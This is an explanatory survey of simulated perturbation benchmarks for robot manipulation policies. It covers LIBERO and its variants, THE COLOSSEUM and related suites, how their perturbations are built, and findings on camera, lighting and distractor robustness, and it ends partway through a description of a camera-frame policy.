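# Perturbation benchmarks in simulation for robot manipulation robustness

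## How simulated manipulation tests work

A perturbation benchmark tests how well a robot's control program copes with change. It starts from a manipulation task, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bowl with a robot arm, that the program already performs well in a physics simulator. Researchers then alter one thing (the light, the camera, the position of the bowl, the wording of the instruction), run the program again and record how far its success rate falls. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) cite two well-known programs that succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard test but never succeed when the objects start slightly away from their training positions. Interpreting such a result requires knowing what the standard test consists of and how the program learned the task.

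### Learning from demonstrations

Roboticists call the control program a policy. Most policies in this field come from imitation learning. People perform a task many times by steering the arm remotely, a computer records the camera images along with the operator's commands, and a neural network learns to produce the commands from the images. The plainest version, behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. For a demonstration of task $T$ with observations $o_0, o_1, \dots$ and operator actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, training minimizes

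$$\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t};\,T),\; a_t\big)$$

where $\pi(o_{\le t};\,T)$ is the policy's output given everything observed up to step $t$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as that output departs from what the operator did. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, trained policies this way on 50 demonstrations per task, which human experts recorded with a desktop 3D controller.

This sum compares actions only on the frames that the operators recorded. It does not measure whether the task succeeds, and it does not directly constrain what the policy does with any other image. A small error can therefore move the arm into a position slightly unlike every demonstration, where the next action is more likely to be wrong, and over a long task the errors compound.

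Most policies in recent tests are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa write the model's input at time $t$ as $o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$, where $I_t$ is the images from one or more cameras, $\ell_t$ is the written instruction and $q_t$ is the robot's joint readings. The output is a list of the next $H$ actions, $A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$, known as an action chunk. Predicting actions in chunks reduces how much errors compound. In OpenVLA, a widely used open model, each action is seven numbers, with three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

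A policy need not execute the whole chunk. The number of actions it executes before taking in new images is the execution horizon. The policy in *MiniWAM* (2026) predicts sixteen actions and executes ten before predicting again. The improved OpenVLA in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) predicts eight and executes all eight. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) evaluates ten models with default horizons ranging from 7 to 50. At LIBERO's rate of 20 actions per second, a policy with a horizon of 50 moves the arm for two and a half seconds using one set of images.

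When Ide and colleagues set the horizon to ten without changing the trained networks, five of the six models in that experiment improved on every part of LIBERO, by 3.4 to 23.8 percentage points. A success rate therefore depends on both the network and the settings used to run it.

### One episode in the simulator

A simulated task begins as a text file. Liu and colleagues show the file for the instruction "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". It lists the table, the cabinet, the bowl and a plate, and gives each movable object a region where it may start. The bowl's region is a square five centimetres across. The file also states the goal as two conditions, that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is in it. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can check both conditions exactly. A policy that works from camera images does not receive those positions.

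One attempt at a task from a given starting scene is an episode. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, set out the procedure for LIBERO in the most detail, and other evaluations follow the same outline:

1. The simulator resets and restores a stored initial state, meaning the positions of the objects and the robot.
2. It runs a few idle steps so that the objects settle. Espinola and colleagues use ten, while *E0.5* (2026) and *MiniWAM* use thirty.
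3. The policy receives the images, the joint readings and the instruction, and returns its next actions.
4. The simulator executes these actions one by one and checks the goal conditions after each. As soon as all of them hold, the episode ends as a success.
5. If the actions run out first, the policy receives new images and the cycle repeats. An episode that exhausts its step budget counts as a failure.

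The step budget varies between papers. *E0.5* and *MiniWAM* both allow 400 steps (20 seconds of robot time) for the shorter LIBERO tasks and 700 steps (35 seconds) for the long ones. Espinola and colleagues allow 900 steps for the long ones, and Liu and colleagues originally allowed 600 for every task.

The outcome is either success or failure, and it depends only on the conditions in the file. A policy that gets the bowl into the drawer succeeds even if it drops the bowl from a height and knocks the plate over on the way. A policy that leaves the bowl resting on the edge of the drawer gets the same failing result as one that never moves the arm.

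Simulated episodes are also not perfectly repeatable. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, ran one policy from the same initial state on two computers with different processors. The simulator's internal values differed from the first step, but the difference didn't appear in the camera images until step 54. It reached the policy's actions at step 58 and the success signal at step 88. Because each action depends on the latest image and affects the next one, a tiny discrepancy can grow until it determines whether the episode succeeds. Comparisons between policies therefore use hundreds of episodes.

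### Standard LIBERO and its neighbours

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, and in particular whether a robot that learns one task after another forgets the earlier ones. They released 130 tasks, with demonstrations for each. Researchers working on VLA models have mostly dropped the lifelong learning part and use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten, as a fixed test.

- LIBERO-Spatial: every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and only their locations tell them apart.
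- LIBERO-Object: every task is to pick up a different named object, such as a can of alphabet soup, and put it in a basket.
- LIBERO-Goal: the objects and their layout stay the same across all ten tasks, and only the goal differs.
- LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10: longer jobs, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, or putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

Each LIBERO task comes with 50 fixed initial states. The usual protocol is to run each state once, for 500 episodes per suite and 2,000 in total. Ide and colleagues call the benchmark with these initial states and its original instructions "standard LIBERO" to distinguish it from the altered versions that others have since built.

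The tests contain no new tasks. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained on up to 500 demonstrations per suite, 50 for each of its ten tasks, then tested on the same ten tasks from starting positions close to the demonstrated ones.

Other simulated benchmarks differ from LIBERO on this point and several more. RLBench is notable among them because *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) built an early and broad perturbation benchmark on it.

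| Benchmark | What it is | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench | 100 tasks in the CoppeliaSim simulator; scripts and motion planners generate the demonstrations, so the supply is unlimited | Pumacay and colleagues |
| ManiSkill | A benchmark of manipulation skills aimed at generalization to unseen objects | Liu and colleagues |
| CALVIN | Chains of five instructions carried out in a row at a table; in the most common version, policies train on three table scenes and face a fourth; the score is the average number of tasks completed | Jiang and colleagues |
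| SimplerEnv | Simulated copies of two real robot set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, built so that results correlate with real ones | Kadam and Parsa |
| RoboCasa | 100 household tasks in simulated kitchens with generated scenes and objects | Kadam and Parsa |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 two-armed tasks on five robot bodies, with random variation in clutter, lighting, background, table height and language | Kadam and Parsa |

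### Scores near the ceiling

In early 2025 Kim and colleagues raised OpenVLA's average success rate on the four LIBERO suites from 76.5% to 97.1% with a better training recipe, which left little room for improvement. Kadam and Parsa list later models at 97.9%, about 98% and 98.6%. The best published results that Jiang and colleagues found for the individual suites are 99.8% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 99.5% on Goal and 98.8% on Long.

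Over 2,000 episodes, the difference between scores of 97.1% and 98.6% is 30 episodes. Jiang and colleagues found that 19.8% of claims of a new best LIBERO score can be shown to be statistically significant from the published averages alone. The other gains may well be real, but the averages are not enough to establish that.

Even so, the benchmark remains popular. In March 2026 alone, 79 new papers on the preprint server arXiv reported LIBERO results. Jiang and colleagues read the full texts and counted only papers that reported a result of their own, and they regard the figure as a lower bound. Much of the field was measuring its progress on a test that had almost stopped distinguishing one policy from another. It had also stopped distinguishing between ways of building policies. Kadam and Parsa point out that several models with no robot pretraining score in the same range as models with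 a great deal of it.

Results from general-purpose AI models suggest that the tasks are not simply easy. Espinola and colleagues gave six such models, with no robot-specific training, control of the simulated arm on LIBERO-Long. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 44% of episodes. On the task of putting two mugs on two plates, the six models together failed all 180 attempts. The comparison with trained policies is imperfect because the models used a different control interface and the arm moved, on average, only about two thirds of the distance they requested. Still, a small model trained on demonstrations nearly solves tasks that are hard for a capable model without them.

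### What a perturbation adds

Pumacay and colleagues begin with the example of a robot that can turn on a stove, which should succeed whatever the size of the knob or the look of the kitchen, in daylight or dim evening light. Suppose a policy learns to turn on one particular stove from 50 demonstrations recorded at midday, then succeeds in 49 of 50 midday trials. An ordinary benchmark would report only this clean success rate of 98%. A perturbation test repeats the same 50 trials with the curtains drawn. If 20 of them succeed, the perturbed success rate is 40%, a drop of 58 percentage points. Only the light has changed, and the knob is in the same place and turns the same way. A drop this large, far beyond the variation between repeated runs, must therefore come from how the policy responds to darker images.

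Statisticians have a name for this kind of change, covariate shift, and Pumacay and colleagues use it to define what their perturbations are. With $x$ for the policy's input and $y$ for the action,

$$p(x_{\text{test}}) \neq p(x_{\text{train}}), \qquad p(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) = p(y_{\text{train}} \mid x_{\text{train}}).$$

The inputs come from a different distribution than in training, but the correct action for any given input stays the same. A stove moved half a metre to the left also fits this definition. The hand must travel somewhere else, but the image shows where, so the rule that connects image to action has not changed. The definition fits less well for two of the benchmark's own fourteen factors, object mass and friction. A heavier pan can look exactly like a lighter one and still need a firmer grip, so the same image can call for different actions.

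Covariate shift directly tests a weakness of behavioral cloning, which fits the policy to inputs from $p(x_{\text{train}})$. Standard LIBERO draws its test inputs from nearly the same distribution, so a high score doesn't show whether the policy memorized the scene or learned a general skill. A policy that memorized the scene matches the image to the demonstrations and replays roughly the motion that went with them, which works as long as the stove, camera and light stay put. A policy that learned the general skill finds the knob, wherever it is, and turns it. Jiang and colleagues compare the situation to a written driving test that one can pass by memorizing the answer key. Passing such a test is not evidence that someone can drive, although many of the people who pass may drive well.

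Both explanations predict 98% success with the curtains open. A memorized motion should fail more often with them closed, but a drop in success doesn't by itself show that the policy memorized the motion, since a policy that can generally find knobs could still have trouble finding them in the dark.

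## How perturbation suites are built

A perturbation suite is a fixed collection of altered tasks with rules for testing policies on them. To build one, researchers choose the base tasks and the factors to vary, set how much each factor may change, write code that edits the scene, decide what a policy may train on, and fix the test episodes. These choices differ so much between suites that results with the same label may not be comparable. For example, one suite's "camera" test turns the camera by about three degrees at most, while another's swings it up to 75 degrees around the table.

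### Two forerunners

For *KitchenShift*, Xing, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained policies on demonstrations from one simulated kitchen, then altered the kitchen and tested the policies without further training. Several later suites share this protocol. Pumacay and colleagues count three tasks and seven factors in *KitchenShift*. Its code release changes the kitchen by rewriting the XML file from which MuJoCo, a physics simulator, builds the scene. Each change is one function call with one setting, such as camera 2, kettle 5, a white marble floor, or a microwave placed closer and at an angle.

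Each factor had fewer than ten settings, according to *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), so a result could depend heavily on which kettles and floors happened to be available.

The code release also fixed a problem with resets. The kitchen environment that Xing and colleagues started from returned to exactly the same state at every reset, so episodes could unfold almost identically, and a policy whose motion worked once could keep succeeding by repeating it. They add a little random noise to the initial state and run the simulator for a random number of steps before each episode. This matters for perturbation tests because an inflated clean success rate inflates every drop measured from it.

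Xie and colleagues sample factor settings at random instead of choosing them from a fixed menu. Their suite, FactorWorld, extends Meta-World, a benchmark in which every task has the same table, table position and background. FactorWorld has 19 tasks and 11 factors: lighting, camera pose, table position, table texture, background texture, distractors (objects with no role in the task), the arm's starting pose, and the texture, size, shape and starting position of the task objects. Each factor has more than 100 possible settings. Textures come from 162 images and distractors from 170 scanned objects.

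Xie and colleagues then split these collections, using half of the texture images and 100 of the scanned objects for training and the rest only for tests. They needed the split because, unlike Xing and colleagues, they trained on varied scenes. Their demonstrations came from between 5 and 100 versions of each scene, and the tests used 100 new values of one factor. Papers use the term "generalization" for both this kind of test and KitchenShift's. This kind measures how well a policy extends from the textures it has seen to other textures, whereas KitchenShift measures how well a policy copes when something changes that never varied in training, which is harder.

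The experiments on FactorWorld used only three of the tasks and seven of the factors. Xie and colleagues left out object size and shape because scripts generate their demonstrations, and it is hard to write a script that handles any object. They also left out the arm's starting pose because users can usually control it. They varied object positions in every episode instead of testing position separately.

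### Choosing tasks and factors

Pumacay and colleagues built THE COLOSSEUM on RLBench, whose demonstrations come from motion planners that steer the arm through marked waypoints. They picked 20 of the 100 tasks, keeping those for which the planner could still find usable waypoints after the scene changed. The tasks range from opening a drawer, which takes fewer than 100 steps, to emptying a dishwasher, which can take more than 1,000.

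Six of THE COLOSSEUM's fourteen factors concern the task objects. In the task of putting wine in a rack, for example, the suite can change the colour, texture or size of either the bottle or the rack. Six more concern the surroundings: light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractor objects and camera pose. The last two are friction and mass.

Not every factor applies to every task. Opening a drawer involves no second object equivalent to the rack, and the simulator's API cannot retexture or resize an object made of several joined shapes, such as the dishwasher. THE COLOSSEUM has 235 test sets across its 20 tasks, rather than the 320 it would have if every task could be tested with each of the fourteen factors, with no changes, and with all changes at once. Averages for different factors may therefore cover different tasks.

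*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording of the instruction and the robot's starting pose, which THE COLOSSEUM does not, and also adds image degradation. It starts from the 40 tasks of the four standard LIBERO suites and defines seven perturbation families: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's initial state, the instruction, lighting, background texture and sensor noise. It divides these into 21 components, although its appendix describes only 20. Lighting, for example, has four components: colour, direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.

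Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, wrote down what such changes do to a task. They define a task as

$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$$

where $l$ is the instruction, $G$ is the test for success and $e$ is the environment. The environment consists of the visual setting $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their initial arrangement $R_0$. A standard LIBERO test keeps everything from training except for tiny changes to $R_0$. LIBERO-PRO replaces one component at a time. It recolours, retextures or resizes objects ($\mathcal{O}$), moves them ($R_0$), rewords the instruction ($l$), or changes the background and lighting ($\mathcal{W}$).

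Besides these four dimensions, the suite has a fifth type of change, which Zhou and colleagues group with the instruction. It replaces the goal $G$ with a new target or action. This is a new task rather than a perturbation, because the correct behaviour changes. Zhou and colleagues allow any mixture of the other changes but keep goal changes separate, because some combinations would be impossible to carry out.

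A policy can also fail because of problems the tuple leaves out, such as a delay between the computer and the motors. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 perturbations by where they enter the control loop. Ten affect the images, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own joints and hand position (proprioception), three the commands sent to the motors, and two the physical scene. Each comes at three severity levels, as these examples show.

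| Point in the loop | Example | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Share of the image hidden | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Instruction | Irrelevant clauses added | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proprioception | Random error in joint angles (standard deviation) | 0.01 rad | 0.03 rad | 0.05 rad |
| Commands | Delay before execution | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| Scene | Factor applied to mass and to friction | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 |

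At LIBERO's rate of 20 actions per second, a delay of five steps is a quarter of a second.

 

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the successor to THE COLOSSEUM, moved the suite to ManiSkill, which runs many copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor. It has 28 tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two. Its 19 factors are eleven visual changes, four language changes, two changes of object size, random starting poses, and a condition that applies everything together. It drops the earlier suite's mass and friction factors. One language change replaces the instruction with one for a different task but keeps the original goal, so a policy that follows the instruction fails.

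### Setting the ranges

The range for textures and distractors is a collection to draw from. THE COLOSSEUM has 213 textures, 20 colours and 78 distractor objects, while LIBERO-Plus has 950 scene textures and 416 distractors. The range for cameras and lights is an interval of numbers, which differs widely between suites. The table below also includes *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which tests policies on household tasks in simulated kitchens.

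| Suite | Camera | Light |
|---|---|---|
| FactorWorld | Position shifted by up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm along each axis | Ambient and diffuse values between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| THE COLOSSEUM | Up to 0.1 in position along each axis and 0.05 in each angle (10 cm and about 3° in the simulator's units) | Red, green and blue values between 0 and 0.5 for three lamps |
| LIBERO-Plus | Distance 1.01 to 2.00 times the original; 15° to 75° around the scene; turned in place by 2° to 10° | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows |
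| LIBERO-MOR | Up to 1, 3 or 5 cm and 5°, 10° or 15° | Intensity raised or lowered by 0.1, 0.4 or 0.75 |
| RoboCasa-Shift | Turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | Intensity cut to 80%, 60% or 40% |

THE COLOSSEUM's camera changes are a much milder test of a policy than those in LIBERO-Plus. Factors within a suite are also hard to compare, because a ten-centimetre camera shift and a new table texture have no common scale. A finding that cameras cause more failures than textures therefore holds only for the ranges tested.

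Some perturbation ranges have to be set for each task. THE COLOSSEUM scales the basketball by 0.75 to 1.25 in the hoop task, but allows only 0.95 to 1.05 in the hockey task. The waypoints scale with the object or move in proportion, so that the planner can still produce a demonstration.

LIBERO-Plus has the most detailed settings for image degradation. Motion blur increases from a radius of 5 to 35, and Gaussian blur from a standard deviation of 1 to 10. Other settings imitate fog, textured glass and a camera that zooms during the exposure. The suite also varies the robot's starting pose by adding random offsets of magnitude 0.1 to 0.5 to the joint positions. The supplement to the CVPR 2026 version gives the same ranges.

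Researchers can set perturbation ranges before or after they see how policies perform. *RoboCasa-Shift* checked only that the altered scenes rendered properly and reset to valid states, then froze the levels before the formal evaluation. It also uses the same random draw for all three levels of a camera shift, so the stronger levels move the camera further in the same direction.

Fei and colleagues used policy results to select their variants. They generated 500 candidates for each combination of the four LIBERO suites and seven families, 14,000 in all, and ran several well-known models on them. They then removed the candidates that all or most of the models solved, balanced the remainder across components, and kept 10,030. Of the 2,000 candidates in each family, 1,076 remained for background textures and 1,142 for lighting, compared with 1,599 for camera changes and 1,601 for sensor noise.

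This selection makes it easier to tell strong policies apart, but the suite is not a random sample of its stated ranges. A policy that scores 60% on LIBERO-Plus would probably handle somewhat more than 60% of camera positions drawn at random from those ranges, because the suite under-represents easy positions.

### From an original task to an altered scene

In one LIBERO task, the robot must move the black bowl that is next to the cookie box onto the plate. A LIBERO-Plus variant of this task might move the outside camera to 1.5 times its original distance. That change would reach the policy as follows.

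1. The variant's filename carries the camera parameters. The instruction and the goal remain those of the original task.
2. When the simulator loads the task, the code that constructs the scene reads the parameters from the filename and moves the camera back along its line of sight. The bowls, the box, the plate and the robot stay where they were.
3. The simulator renders the images. In the outside view, objects near the centre of the scene appear about two thirds as wide as before, with more of the surroundings visible at the edges. The view from the wrist camera, which sits on the robot's hand, has not changed.
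4. The policy receives these images with the usual joint readings and instruction, and returns its actions.
5. The simulator checks the original condition, that the bowl is on the plate.

Nothing physical has moved, so a recorded motion that solved the original scene from the same starting state should also solve this one.

Moving the bowl, by contrast, would make the recorded motion close the gripper on empty air. The new position also has to be chosen carefully because, as in every LIBERO-Spatial task, only location distinguishes the target bowl from its double. If a random shift moved the target across the table, the instruction would describe no bowl, or the wrong one. Fei and colleagues therefore allow only shifts that preserve the spatial relation in the instruction.

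Extra objects go into the task file that lists the scene's contents. New wall textures and lights go into the XML file that describes the scene's appearance, and new joint angles go through the same scene-building code as camera changes. Sensor noise alters the images directly. For language perturbations, a large language model rewrites the instruction and the scene stays the same.

THE COLOSSEUM keeps its settings in one configuration file, where a researcher can switch on any compatible combination. This makes it easy to add a factor or test two together, but two laboratories can also easily run slightly different tests under the same name.

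### Fixing the training data

THE COLOSSEUM requires everyone to train on demonstrations without perturbations, so that the perturbations are new to the policy at test time. Everyone generates 100 demonstrations for each of the 20 tasks with every perturbation switched off. These demonstrations still include RLBench's ordinary variety, such as different starting positions for objects and instructions to open the top, middle or bottom drawer. The tests also vary the positions but use a single version of each instruction. Morgan and colleagues also train on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task.

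When policies learn from the same demonstrations, a difference in robustness points to the learning method or to pretraining, but fixing the demonstrations doesn't separate the two. Morgan and colleagues, for example, compare ACT with $\pi_{0.5}$ using the same 100 demonstrations per task. ACT is a small policy that they train from scratch, whereas $\pi_{0.5}$ is a VLA model already trained on web data and data from other robots.

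For the three LIBERO suites, by contrast, Fei, Zhou, Chen and their colleagues mainly download models that other groups have trained and test them unchanged. This takes little compute and evaluates the models that people actually use. But when one model proves more robust than another, the cause is harder to identify, because the models may differ in architecture, pretraining, image augmentation and the demonstrations used for the final stage of training. The tests also don't prevent a later team from training on scenes much like the perturbed ones. A high score from such a model would show that the training worked, but it would no longer measure how the model handles unfamiliar changes.

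### Fixing the test episodes

The last decision is how many episodes to run and from which starting scenes. For a policy with true success rate $p$, the standard error of the rate measured over $n$ independent episodes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

THE COLOSSEUM runs 25 episodes per task and factor. At a success rate of $p = 0.5$, this gives a standard error of 10 percentage points, so single-task results are rough, although averages over many tasks are much steadier. Colosseum V2 runs 200 episodes, which lowers the error to 3.5 points. Faster simulation made the increase possible, and Morgan and colleagues report that an evaluation of this size takes less than half a day. LIBERO-PRO keeps LIBERO's original 50 episodes per task.

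LIBERO-Plus spreads its trials over 10,030 different variants. This covers the perturbation ranges well but provides little evidence of how reliably a policy handles any one scene.

Chen and colleagues designed LIBERO-MOR around matched pairs. A fixed list specifies five seeds for each of the 40 tasks, which gives 200 clean episodes. Every perturbed episode shares its task, seed and initial state with one of them. With 22 perturbations at three levels, the total comes to

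$$40 \times 22 \times 3 \times 5 = 13{,}200$$

perturbed episodes per model. Pairing removes the chance that the perturbed episodes simply began from harder positions. All seven models also run with an execution horizon of ten, which removes one difference between them but may not suit each model equally well.

The clean and perturbed runs in LIBERO-MOR may differ in more than the perturbation. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 97% of clean episodes, but each of the 22 perturbations lowers that to 76% or less at its mildest level, even JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible. Adding one distractor object lowers success to 75.5%, while adding five lowers it only to 93%. An unintended difference between the two sets of runs would explain this pattern more easily than sensitivity to almost every slight change. Until the cause is known, comparisons between perturbations are safer to rely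 on than the size of the drop from the clean rate.

The table sets the seven main suites side by side. "Restricted" means that the protocol specifies which demonstrations a policy trains on.

| Suite | Simulator or base benchmark | Factors | Tasks | Test episodes | Training restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitchenShift | MuJoCo | 7 | 3 | Fewer than 10 settings per factor | Yes, unshifted kitchen |
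| FactorWorld | Meta-World | 11 (7 studied) | 19 (3 studied) | 100 new values per factor | Yes, 5 to 100 varied scenes |
| THE COLOSSEUM | RLBench | 14 | 20 | 25 per task and factor | Yes, 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task |
| LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO | 7 families, 21 components | 40 | 10,030 variants | No |
| LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO | 4 dimensions, plus goal changes | 40 | 50 per task | No |
| Colosseum V2 | ManiSkill | 19 | 28 | 200 per task and factor | Yes, 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task |
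| LIBERO-MOR | LIBERO | 22, at 3 levels | 40 | 13,200 perturbed and 200 clean per model | No |

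## Lighting, textures, distractors and camera pose

New lighting, a repainted table and a moved camera don't change the motion the robot should make, but they affect policies to very different degrees. In most recent tests, if a new background lowers a policy's success rate by a few points, moving its external camera lowers the rate far more.

### Early results on flat-image and 3D policies

In 2024 Pumacay and colleagues trained four policies on THE COLOSSEUM and found that changing one factor typically reduced the success rate by 30 to 50% relative to the unperturbed rate. For example, a policy with an unperturbed success rate of 40% would fall to between 20% and 28%. Distractors and changes to object colour and lighting caused the largest drops.

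Two of the policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, used only 2D colour images. The other two, PerAct and RVT, also used depth images to reconstruct the scene in 3D. PerAct fills a one-metre cube with a million small cells, each recording whether something is there and what colour it is. RVT builds a cloud of coloured points and redraws it from fixed virtual viewpoints. The 3D policies succeeded more often, and their performance dropped less under perturbations. Camera changes had little effect on them because the reconstructed scene looks much the same wherever the real camera is.

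The 3D policies' advantage depends on measured depth and on knowing where the camera is. In their real-robot test, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the camera at each new position. 3D reconstruction also doesn't correct for colour changes, and the 3D policies remained sensitive to coloured light, repainted objects and distractors. The comparison with 2D policies is also rough, because those policies failed some tasks completely even without a perturbation.

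Distractors have since become one of the milder perturbations. Fei and colleagues found that extra objects only slightly reduced success for five of the models they tested on LIBERO-Plus, although moving the target object reduced it sharply. In LIBERO-MOR, distractor objects have the highest average retention of all 22 perturbations, at 78.0%. Pretraining may be one reason. Distractors hardly affected MVP-MLP in 2024, and Pumacay and colleagues suggest that its image encoder had learned from cluttered real-world pictures. Another reason may be that many LIBERO training scenes already contain objects irrelevant to the task.

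### The effect of a wrist camera

LIBERO-Plus moves the outside camera and leaves the wrist camera alone. Before fixing the final set of variants, Fei and colleagues measured these success rates, in percent:

| Policy | No change | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
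| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' improved version of OpenVLA. The first two OpenVLA-OFT rows are the most informative comparison, because the two versions differ mainly in whether they receive wrist images. The wrist camera adds less than two points on the unchanged tasks, but 43 points when the outside camera moves. The version with a wrist camera still has one familiar image, so its 59.7% success rate doesn't measure how well it interprets the unfamiliar one. The version without a wrist camera is a closer test of that, and it fails five times out of six when the outside camera moves.

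With or without a wrist camera, the model loses less than five points when the background changes. Other models lose much more. WorldVLA, for example, falls from 79.1% to 14.5%.

A wrist camera doesn't guarantee robustness to camera changes either, since $\pi_0$ uses one and scores only 15.8%. But that score seems to depend on how a team trained its copy of the model. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured 68.0% for the official LIBERO version of $\pi_0$ on all 1,599 camera variants in the released benchmark. *One View, One Action* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured 17.2% with its own copy. A camera score therefore describes one trained network and may be a poor guide to others with the same name.

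### The black-image test

Altered lighting lowered the success rates of several models in LIBERO-Plus by only about ten points. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to almost zero when every image was black, but three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their episodes when only the outside camera's image was black.

The wrist image alone was therefore enough for roughly half of the episodes. Fei and colleagues argue that lighting changes mostly affect the outside view, while the wrist camera still gets a fairly stable close-up of the objects and the gripper. The results for policies without a wrist camera fit this explanation. Under altered lighting, OpenVLA-OFT drops 11 points with its wrist camera and 27 without it. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only the outside view, drop 72, 57 and 50 points.

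A small drop in performance under new lighting is thus weak evidence that a policy can interpret the newly lit scene, because the policy may be relying on a second image that has hardly changed. The test doesn't show how much a policy relies on the wrist image when both images are available. It may also understate how useful the wrist image is, because a black frame is unlike anything in the training data.

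### Why a moved camera is harder than a new texture

Most policies output movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's base, but they see the scene from the camera's position. Suppose the hand must move by $\Delta p$ to reach a bowl. In the camera's coordinates the same movement is

$$\Delta p^{c} = R\,\Delta p,$$

where the rotation $R$ depends on which way the camera points. The image shows a flattened version of $\Delta p^{c}$, scaled down with distance. If the camera never moves during training, $R$ and the scale hardly change, and the network can learn a fixed rule that turns a position in the image into a movement of the arm. Nothing in the training data penalizes this shortcut.

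Changing the tabletop texture leaves the bowl at the same pixels, so the policy's rule for converting image positions into arm movements still holds, and the policy only has to recognize the bowl against a different pattern. Moving the camera makes that rule wrong, even if the policy recognizes every object. If the camera swings 30° around the table, a policy that applies the old rule will aim about 30° off and miss a bowl 30 centimetres away by about 15 centimetres. If the camera moves back, the gap between hand and bowl looks smaller, so the same policy will stop short.

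Lyu and colleagues tested how much of the performance loss comes from the image by converting images from the moved camera back to the original viewpoint. They used per-pixel depth and exact camera positions from the simulator and left the policy unchanged. On the camera variants of LIBERO-Goal, the correction raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 79.7% to 90.4%, and from 35.5% to 82.9% under the most severe shifts. On LIBERO-Long, it raised success from 35.3% to 76.1%. The images from the moved camera therefore contained most of the information the policy needed, but the policy could not use it from the new viewpoint.

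Their measurements also show that a fixed rule from pixels to movements doesn't fully explain the policy's behaviour. At the start of an episode, the direction of the planned movement was off by only 1 to 4°, far less than the camera had turned. Its length was off by 17 to 28%, which the correction reduced to 3 to 10%. The wrist image and joint readings may keep the direction roughly right. A policy trained on ten tasks may also begin each one with a similar movement, whatever the outside camera shows.

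Another control by Lyu and colleagues suggests that an unfamiliar view can be worse than an outdated one. They gave the policies an old picture from the training viewpoint, taken from a different starting state of the task, with the arm drawn in its current position. The objects in the picture were slightly out of place and stayed still even when the robot moved the actual objects. With this picture and the live wrist image, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 68.0% with the live view from the moved camera. $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 76.5% to 82.7%, but OpenVLA-OFT fell from 62.5% to 52.8%. The two improvements are partly due to LIBERO starting objects close to their training positions.

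The full *HOMEWARD* method estimates depth and the new camera position with VGGT, a pretrained network that reconstructs 3D scenes from images, instead of taking them from the simulator. It then uses them to redraw the scene from the training viewpoint. On LIBERO-Goal, this step alone lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 72.8%, because VGGT broke the thin moving arm into scattered pieces. Drawing the arm from its joint readings, which give its exact shape, raised success to 91.4%. Over all 1,599 camera variants, the method raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 76.5% to 95.1%. It can reduce success when the camera has barely moved, as on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale, where OpenVLA-OFT fell from 93.5% to 87.4%.

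*CoRe-VLA* (2026) reports a similar recovery in a separate experiment on 100 LIBERO tasks. With the outside camera moved 0.9 metres, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in only 13.8% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 5.9%. After the view was restored, they succeeded in 71.5% and 55.1%.

### Predicting actions in another frame

If fixed robot coordinates are part of the problem, policies that express movements in another coordinate frame should cope better with moved cameras. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, built such a policy, called MCF-Proto. At each step it works as follows:

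1. The network predicts a rotation $R_t$ from the images and the instruction. This rotation defines a local frame for the current movement.
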